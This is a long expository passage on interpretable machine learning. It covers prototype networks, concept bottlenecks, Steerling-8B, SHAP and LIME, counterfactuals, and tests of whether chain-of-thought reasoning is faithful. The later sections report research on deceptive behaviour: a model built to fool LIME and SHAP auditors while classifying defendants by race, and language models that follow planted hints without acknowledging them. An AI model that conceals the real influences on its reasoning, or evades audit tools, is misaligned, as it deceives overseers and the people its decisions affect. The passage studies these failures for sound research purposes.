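Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. They called it ProtoPNet, and the stored parts are its prototypes. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers.
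2. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and there are ten for each of 200 species. The network measures the distance *d* between every patch and every prototype.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the closest patch and gives it the score log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The smaller the distance, the higher the score.
4. It multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

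In a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match for a prototype showing another clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, while the best match for one showing a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A user can compare the matching pictures and check the addition, much as with a points score.

Training minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

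Clst is the average squared distance between a training photograph and the nearest prototype of its own species. Sep is minus the average squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other species. Together they pull photographs towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any real picture, so the program replaces it with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. It then adjusts the weights in step 4, with a penalty on those that connect a prototype to other species. This discourages explanations such as "it's a robin because it doesn't look like a crow".

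The effect on accuracy depended on the underlying image network. Chen and colleagues tried six, using photographs cropped to the bird. With one, the prototypes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.0%, and with another they lowered it from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding the totals from three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box, but a reader would have up to 6,000 prototypes to examine. On uncropped photographs, the combined version reached 80.8%, while the best competing network reached 86.5%. *Interpretable Deep Learning Classifier by Detection of Prototypical Parts* (2022) reports that a ProtoPNet for medical images of kidney stones performed within 3% of the ordinary network it was built on.

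The main objection is that the ordinary network in step 1 still determines what counts as similar. A user who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the network matched them by colour, shape or something no person would notice. According to a review, *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the similarity scores. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to judge such matches and found a gap between the similarities that prototype networks use and those that people see.

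One response, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), estimates how much each prototype depends on properties such as colour, shape and texture. This is useful, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was meant to work without one. Another response is to make bad prototypes easy to remove. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) finds many equally good ProtoPNets at once, so a user who spots a prototype that matches the background can switch to a model that lacks it instead of waiting for retraining.

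### Putting names to the intermediate steps

A radiologist would probably prefer an explanation that names a bone spur to one that shows another patient's knee. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had graded the overall severity of arthritis and ten signs of it, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. One network, *g*, estimates the ten signs from the pixels. A second, *f*, predicts the severity from those ten estimates alone. The layer of ten units between them is the concept bottleneck.

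Training needs two losses, one for the final prediction and one for the concepts:

*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ *L*(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the X-ray, *y* the true severity and *c*ⱼ the radiologist's grade for sign *j*. A larger λ puts more weight on predicting the signs correctly. The two networks can also be trained separately, with *f* learning from the radiologists' grades, or in sequence, with *f* learning from the estimates of an already trained *g*.

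Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on the knees and on the same 200 bird species. For the birds, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| *f* and *g* separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| *g* first, then *f* | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
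| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because doctors use these same signs to decide how severe the arthritis is. The bottleneck matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the X-rays. On the birds, it was at least 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. But it was more accurate when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48.2%.

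The design also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist thinks the "bone spur" on the screen is a flaw in the image, she can change that one estimate and *f* will recalculate the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded grades. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation is optimistic because it treats the recorded grades as the truth, but a radiologist at work can be wrong.

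Corrections didn't always help. When the researchers set λ to just 0.01 in the knee task, replacing the estimates with the true grades made the predictions slightly worse. The second network had learned to use the ten numbers in a way that didn't match their labels.

The other drawback is that somebody has to choose the right concepts and label them in the training data. The researchers tested whether they could skip this by looking for the bird attributes inside the ordinary network after training. Their probes got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck.

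### Hidden information in the concepts

A concept unit can be accurate and still carry information beyond what its label describes. Researchers call this leakage, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a simple test for it. A network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its bottleneck has only two concepts, such as "is a 3" and "is a 4". Knowing whether a digit is a 3 or a 4 gives the answer for those two digits but doesn't help with the other eight, half of which are odd. If all ten digits are equally common, that knowledge alone allows at most 60% accuracy.

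But the units hold probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. Suppose 7s tend to get a 2% chance of being a 3, while 6s get 0.1%. Both numbers correctly indicate "not a 3", but the second network can use the difference to tell odd from even. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above what the true concepts allow, so if they allow 60%, a network that got 75% of the digits right would have 15 points of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where, for example, the unit for wing colour also carries information about the beak.

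In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network classifies a person in a photograph as male partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the unit for "young". This kind of leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the predictions worse. In lending, a unit called "stable employment" could carry information about an applicant's race, and an inspector who relied on the label would miss it.

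*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual design isn't a real bottleneck, because training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from holding other information. One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the second network sees it. Another is to train the second network on the true concepts, so that it never learns to use the extra information. The second remedy raised the error on the birds from 19.9% to 24.0%, which suggests that some of the jointly trained network's accuracy may have come from leakage. Designs that give each concept a list of numbers to recover accuracy tend to leak even more.

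A developer can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a photograph of a truck might get the labels of a frog, and then retraining the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so with ten equally common classes the network should be right 10% of the time, and any accuracy above that is leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its own design showed no sign of leakage, while another design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. So leakage is avoidable in at least some settings, but concept labels alone are no evidence that a developer has avoided it.

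### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at a company called Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. It fills in missing tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next token. The researchers also tested the concept layer with ordinary language models, and it works with those too.

Ten concepts are enough for a model that assesses knees, but a model that can write about anything needs thousands, and nobody had a suitable list. The researchers had another language model describe 44 million passages of text with short tags, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared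 in each passage of the training text.

To check whether the concepts meant something to people, the team showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators recognised a clear idea in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second, blind test on 34 concepts, they rated how well names fit the concepts, giving machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The machine-written names therefore describe the word lists well, though a fair number of the lists are hard for anyone to interpret.

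An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. To score a possible word, it multiplies *h* by that word's own list of weights, *W*, and adds up the products. Steerling first rewrites *h* as a sum of three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as *h*, and an activity between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The model learns the unnamed concepts for itself, and there are about three for every named one. The remainder is what is left of *h* after subtracting the concepts. Because the word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, it splits exactly into the same three parts.

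Suppose *h* has just two numbers, (1.5, 0.9), and the weights for the word "court" are (2, 1). The score is then 1.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, and it might break down like this:

| Part | Activity × direction | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tennis" (named) | 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0) | 1.6 |
| "Law" (named) | 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
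| Remainder | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | (1.5, 0.9) | 3.9 |

A reader can see that "court" scored well mainly because of "tennis", that "law" added little, and that removing "tennis" from the sum would lower the score by exactly 1.6. In the finished model, up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

The training loss has four terms. The first measures how well the model predicts the missing text, and the second how well it detects the named concepts. The third pushes the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones don't, and the fourth penalizes overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. The concept labels apply to whole passages, so the model only has to detect a concept somewhere in the passage. If it gives "tennis" a 50% chance at each of two missing tokens and zero elsewhere, the chance for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

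### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues report that, on average, concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to a prediction, and 89.3% after they trained the model to follow instructions. But these figures count named and unnamed concepts together. In the "court" example, the same calculation gives 85%, although named concepts contribute only 1.8 of the 3.9 points, or 46%. So we can't tell from the published figures how much named concepts contribute to a typical prediction.

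Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the researchers tried this and decided that the model lost too much ability. They had also reduced the overlap between named and unnamed concepts in an earlier stage of training, but it nearly doubled during instruction training (from 1.546 to 2.863 on their measure). The arithmetic is still exact, but the overlap makes the credit that "tennis" receives more arbitrary, since an unnamed concept may carry some of the same information.

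The researchers acknowledge that leakage is a danger here too. Early in training, they guarded against it by often replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct labels. They later phased this out because no labels are available when the model is in use.

Even a perfect split would explain only the last step. It would show that "tennis" was active, but the layers that made it active would be as hard to read as those of any other language model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

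Users can also turn a concept up or down, much as Koh's radiologist could correct a sign. The first version of the model responded poorly to these adjustments, and about a third of the concepts never became active however far the researchers turned them up. After extra training to improve this control, the model scored 1.148 out of 2 on a combined measure of how well the text expressed the concept and how well it read. This was no better than the 1.156 the first version scored when the concept was described in the prompt instead.

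### What did the concept layer cost?

The researchers trained small models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computing used for training by a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models get bigger.

The experiment supports the claim that the performance penalty doesn't grow, at least over that range, but it gives a less reliable estimate of the penalty's size. Every model had the same library of concepts, which made up about 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model but only 4% in Steerling. The library therefore held back the smallest models most, which exaggerates how quickly the design improves with size. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their preferred formula allows for it. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than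 expected from the smaller models.

At full size, Steerling was compared only with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the 57.8% mean of six open models of similar size, which ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models' developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing, which may explain some or all of the difference. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% mean of five competitors. The paper calls this competitive for the computing used, but without a comparison to an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from making the model readable.

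Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that its design adds little overhead, since it offers Steerling through a product called Clarity. It has not tested the design at anything near the size of the leading models. Its researchers calculate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of the weights at that size, and infer that a readable frontier model is feasible. This is a reasonable guess about the overhead, but it doesn't show that 33,732 concepts, or even a million, would be enough to describe what such a model is doing.

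### Cutting most of the connections

OpenAI has tried to make the inner layers themselves easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all of their weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They used the usual loss for predicting text, but after each step the training program kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. Each unit then had few connections, so it was feasible to trace which units affected which.

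The researchers gave these models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in a sentence or two. One unit detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

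Sparse models come closer than a concept layer to showing how a network calculates, but they needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Closing quotation marks is also a much simpler task than deciding on a loan.

### Readable decisions for some people

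An organisation that can't make its whole model readable might settle for making some of its decisions readable. A hybrid model uses simple rules for the cases they handle well and sends the rest to a black box, which could be a deep network. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts new offences from the COMPAS data:

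1. No earlier crimes and aged 30 or over? Predict no new offence.
2. More than five earlier crimes and aged 24 to 30? Predict a new offence.
3. One to three earlier crimes and aged 30 or over? Predict no new offence.
4. Otherwise, ask a random forest.

One way to build such a model is to train the forest first, then search for the best list of rules, penalizing each rule much as GOSDT penalizes each leaf of a tree. The list must also cover at least a chosen share of the cases. A developer who wants more of the decisions to be readable can raise that share and accept any loss of accuracy.

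The example also shows the main problem, which is that the rules can decide a smaller share of cases for some groups than for others. None of its rules applies to anyone under 24, so every defendant of that age gets a decision from the forest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how common such differences are. They define a group's coverage as the share of its members whose decisions come from the rules, and the disparity as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage. If the rules decide 70% of cases for defendants aged 30 or over and 20% for those under 26, the disparity is 0.5.

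The researchers tested four ways of building hybrids on the COMPAS data and on two American datasets about income and employment. For each method they used ten settings, retrained the model 1,000 times per setting on resampled data, and kept the versions nearly as accurate as the best. The disparities by age, sex and race were often large and in several cases close to 1, meaning one group nearly always got a readable decision and another nearly always got the black box. The disparities tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases, which is where a hybrid is most useful as a compromise. With one method on the COMPAS data, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other racial groups.

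These tests always used a random forest as the black box, and a deep network might lead to different rules. But the unequal coverage comes from the rules, so there is no obvious reason to expect a deep network to remove it.

The disparity was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers changed two of the programs to reject any list of rules with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This also greatly reduced the disparity on new cases, with little effect on accuracy and only slightly longer lists. It often narrowed the differences between groups in the predictions themselves, too.

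The change did little for individuals, though. Near-best hybrids still often disagreed about which people the rules should cover. One model might give a defendant a decision she can read and dispute, while another, equally accurate and even-handed between groups, might decide her case by a vote of a hundred trees.

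## Can an opaque system give true explanations of its decisions?

Most networks in use have neither prototypes nor a concept layer, but a bank that uses such a network still has to give Dana an explanation. It can run a separate program that produces a post-hoc explanation, or use a system that writes a self-explanation, an account of its own decision. Either kind can sound convincing without being faithful to what the network computed, so researchers have devised ways to test whether an explanation is faithful.

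### A straight line near one applicant

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It doesn't try to describe the whole network, only how the network behaves for people similar to Dana:

1. Create several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly changing her late payments, debt and years in the job.
2. Run the network on each of them and record the risk.
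3. Give each imaginary applicant a weight that shrinks with the distance *D* from Dana, commonly exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly it shrinks.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the recorded risks, so that the closest applicants count most.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any model that accepts queries, even a secret one. It can also expose serious faults. When Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, LIME's explanations highlighted the snow.

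But the result depends on σ, and nobody knows the right value. Suppose that, with Dana's other facts fixed, the network predicts a 30% risk for anyone with debts up to 40% of income and a 40% risk for anyone above 50%, with the risk rising in a straight line in between. Dana's debts are 45% of her income, so her predicted risk is 35%. If the imaginary applicants are spread evenly between 40% and 50% debt, the fitted line rises one point of risk per point of debt. If they are spread evenly between 15% and 75%, it rises only a quarter of a point. Each line is the best fit for its range, but neither shows that reducing her debts below 40% of income would not lower Dana's predicted risk any further.

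### Dividing the credit between inputs

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It divides a model's output among its inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Take an applicant whom another bank has accepted, and a model with two inputs, income and debt. To see what the score would be "without" an input, the program replaces it with the value for a typical applicant. The approval score is 0.2 with neither of the applicant's own values, 0.3 with income only, 0.4 with debt only and 0.8 with both. Shapley's rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

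| Order | Income contributes | Debt contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.6, exactly the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. With *n* inputs, the general formula for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

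where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the score when the program uses the applicant's own values only for the inputs in *S*. Ten inputs require 1,024 scores and thirty require over a billion, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample of sets. For models built from decision trees, a faster exact method exists.

The calculation depends on a choice about how to divide joint effects. Income alone raises the score by 0.1 and debt alone raises it by 0.2, which accounts for half of the 0.6 increase. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, so it can't be attributed to either one separately. Shapley's rule gives each input half of it because the rule treats inputs symmetrically. Dividing the 0.3 in proportion to the separate effects would instead credit income with a total of 0.2 and debt with 0.4, which would also be consistent with the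 model.

Very different models can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a second model gives 0.2 with neither value, 0.45 with income only, 0.55 with debt only and 0.8 with both. It has no joint effect, but the Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.35. If both models accept anyone above 0.5, an applicant with the same debt and a typical income scores 0.4 on the first and is refused a loan, but scores 0.55 on the second and gets one. The explanation for the applicant who scored 0.8 is the same under both models, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

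The results also depend on the choice of replacement values. Comparing the applicant with a typical accepted customer instead of a typical applicant changes every number in the table. Many programs average over replacements drawn from real records, which can create impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model's training data contained no one like that, so its output for such a person may be meaningless.

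A dishonest developer can design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model for the COMPAS data that classified real defendants by race alone. The model also detected the artificial cases that the explanation tools LIME and SHAP generate, and classified those by an irrelevant column. The explanations then tended to point to the irrelevant column, although the trick worked somewhat less well on SHAP than on LIME. An auditor who has only such explanations could approve a model that discriminates in every real case.

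Madsen and colleagues try to solve the replacement problem during training. Steerling is trained to fill in hidden words, so it learns to represent missing information. A program can therefore measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by hiding it, which gives the model a kind of input that was common in its training. Most networks have no learned marker for missing information, and a loan model would need retraining to acquire one.

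### When the methods disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues published *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and even whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work and had no principled way to settle them.

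Explanation methods can disagree even when each is working correctly. Suppose a model starts everyone at a risk of 10%. It adds 40 points if the applicant has several late payments or a poor outside credit score, but no more for having both. It adds 10 points for a short time in the job. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 60%. One common method removes each fact in turn and measures the change. Removing either the late payments or the poor credit score changes nothing, because the other still adds the 40 points. Removing the short time in the job lowers the risk by 10 points, so this method ranks it first. Shapley's rule gives 20 points each to the late payments and the credit score and 10 to the short time in the job, so it ranks the time in the job last.

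Both calculations are correct, but one shows what would happen if only this fact were removed, and the other shows the fact's fair share of the result. The applicant asked only why, which doesn't specify either method, so a bank that may choose the method can also choose, within limits, the reason it gives.

### Heat maps

For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the output. The simplest kind measures, for each pixel, how much the score for a label such as "husky" would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

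Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other explaining "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem. A map could also look just as sensible for a network that is always wrong.

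Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested a similar worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. Scrambling the weights destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a popular method. Maps from guided backpropagation, another popular method, barely changed until the scrambling reached the lowest layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without recognising objects.

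A map that fails this test can't explain what the network has learned. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can change along with the weights and still mislead. Adebayo later helped create Steerling, and the Steerling paper makes a broader argument that there is no reason to expect outside explanations of these networks to be valid, because nobody trained the networks to make them so.

### Statements that anyone can test

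A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision: "had your debts been lower, you would have been accepted". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving such statements to people affected by automated decisions in 2017. A program finds one by searching for the imaginary applicant *x*′ that minimizes

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

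Here *f* is the model, *y*′ is the output needed for acceptance, and *d* is the distance from the real applicant *x*. A large λ forces the search to reach the desired output, and the second term keeps the changes small.

A counterfactual is either true or false, unlike a Shapley value, which depends on a convention for dividing credit among the inputs. Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual by entering the changed facts and seeing whether the decision changes.

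But several counterfactuals can be true at once. Under the bank's three-question tree, Dana would have gotten the loan with one late payment instead of three, with debts of 40% of income instead of 45%, or with two years in her job instead of one. Which change is smallest depends on how many percentage points of debt count as equal to a year of work. Somebody has to set that rate, and it should probably reflect what Dana can do. She could wait a year, but by then some of her late payments would also have dropped out of the two-year window, and the bank might have replaced the model.

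A true counterfactual can also leave out the most important factor. Suppose a model adds ten percentage points of risk for living in a certain district, which raises an applicant's risk from 15% to 25% when the limit is 20%. The bank could truthfully write that the applicant would have been accepted with lower debts. The applicant would have no reason to suspect that the district affected the decision. Someone checking for discrimination needs access to the model so that they can choose which facts to change.

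### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation that always matched the network would be a readable replacement for it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some decisions. An explanatory model that is right 90% of the time gets the network's decision wrong for 200 of the bank's 2,000 test borrowers, and a customer can't tell whether she is one of them.

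A program could find those 200 by comparing the two outputs, and withhold the explanation when they differ. Cases where the outputs agree for different reasons are harder to find. Rudin suspects that this happened when ProPublica's model of COMPAS appeared to show that race raised the scores. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

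Her argument proves less than it seems to because it assumes that a faithful explanation must be complete. "With debts of 40% you would have been accepted" can be true of a network with billions of weights without being able to replace the network. The exact formula that the bank's small network applies in Dana's region is also correct within that region. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg made a related point about language systems in 2020. They argued that perfect faithfulness may be out of reach, so researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing.

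So a post-hoc explanation can be true when it makes a narrow claim that can be checked against the model. An explanation presented as *the* reason for a decision is much harder to defend. These replies also don't answer Rudin's practical objection. If something goes wrong, the bank has to find out whether the fault is in the network or in the explanation, so it has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

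### Systems that give their own reasons

Researchers can train a system to produce its own reasons instead of attaching a second program to explain it. Work on this with modern neural networks began to grow quickly in 2016, in two forms.

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built a system that selects the words it relies on. It read beer reviews and predicted how the reviewer had rated, for example, the smell. One network selected some of the words, and a second network, which saw only those words, predicted the rating. Training minimized

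prediction error + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of breaks between them

so the selections tended to be short, continuous phrases. The design gives a real guarantee: a word that the first network left out can't influence the second network directly.

But it has the same weakness as a concept bottleneck. The first network processes the whole review, so it can infer the rating and encode it in its selection, for instance by selecting a comma in good reviews and a full stop in bad ones. The second network would then predict the rating perfectly from punctuation. Penalties for length don't prevent this, and later researchers found that such systems do sometimes use codes that no reader would accept as reasons.

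The other form of explanation is a written sentence. Also in 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to justify its identification of birds, with sentences such as "this is a cardinal because it has a red crest". The training rewarded sentences typical of the species. But a sentence can be typical of cardinals without being true of the photograph, and a follow-up paper reported that such systems sometimes mentioned features that weren't visible. Even a visible feature may have played no part in the identification. The system had learned what people say about birds, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition without having used it.

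### Reasoning on the page

Modern language models can write a justification for almost anything, and many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought has an advantage over a justification written afterwards, because the model produces each token from the tokens before it, so the written steps can affect the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after reading only the first tenth of its reasoning, the rest probably didn't affect the answer. If changing "debts are 45% of income" to "35%" changes the answer from "refuse" to "lend", the answer depended on that line. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the influence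 of the reasoning in these tests varied substantially from task to task.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that such tests can confuse. Cutting the text short shows whether a model can reach its answer without the full reasoning, while planting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. As the paper's title suggests, the outcome depends on how hard the task is. A model can't easily solve a long problem without keeping intermediate results somewhere. A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), similarly reports that reading a model's reasoning is an effective way to monitor it when the task requires several steps. A decision like Dana's, with three facts and one cut-off, may be easy enough for a large model to make before it writes anything.

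A model's stated reasoning can influence its answer and still omit other influences. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

### Planting a hint

That experiment led to the standard test of faithfulness for written reasoning:

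1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The test works because the researcher planted the cause and so knows part of the true explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young reports that the unfaithful reasoning in that study was longer, on average, than the faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

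Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 of nearly 36,000 trials the model switched to it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table shows five of the models, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Acknowledged, by the AI judge | Acknowledged, by keywords plus a panel of AI judges | Hint keywords in the reasoning | Hint keywords in the final answer |
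|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The best result, 89.9%, is much higher than 25%, but Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, so they were probably easier to mention. Model size made little difference. Two models that each had 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

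The last column matters most for someone in Dana's position, because customers usually see the answer and not the reasoning. Across all 12 models, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Counting keywords is a crude measure, but it is unlikely to account for such a wide gap. The answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never mentioned the hint. A bank that passed on only the final answer would be leaving out parts of the model's stated reasoning, which may itself be incomplete.

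The models' explanations acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a false claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. The explanations therefore omitted ordinary social influences more often than flagrant ones, and the ordinary ones are probably the greater concern in lending.

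### How far to trust the test

The figures depend heavily on who judges. For Qwen3.5-27B, Young's two methods differ by 30 percentage points on the same texts. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 30-model replication by the research group Redwood Research, shows why. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about contract law after seeing a label that gave the answer as B. It worked through the relevant rule, arrived at B, and then noted that the label confirmed it. An older Claude model judged that this reasoning relied on the label, while a newer one judged that DeepSeek-R1 would have reached B anyway, and nobody can say for certain which was right.

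Redwood couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek-R1 with the newer judge, but came close with the older one. Some of the apparent progress since 2025 may therefore come from more lenient judging.

Anthropic had by then said in several safety reports that the test no longer worked on its own models, because they had largely stopped following hints. But in the replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, still followed one hint, a small black square beside a wrong option, on 24% of the questions where it could. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely mentioned them. However, companies now release only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hints.

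The replication also found that all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, typically by 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from the method, because a right hint only counts when the model first got the question wrong, and a model sometimes corrects itself on a second try without help. Excluding questions that a model could solve in repeated attempts still left a gap of 19 points. An earlier study that Young cites found a larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

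One possible reason is that a model can usually find a sound argument for a correct answer, so it doesn't need to mention what led it to that answer. If so, written reasoning will be least complete when an improper influence and legitimate evidence support the same answer. For example, a model that marked Dana down because of her surname could truthfully cite her late payments and leave out the surname.

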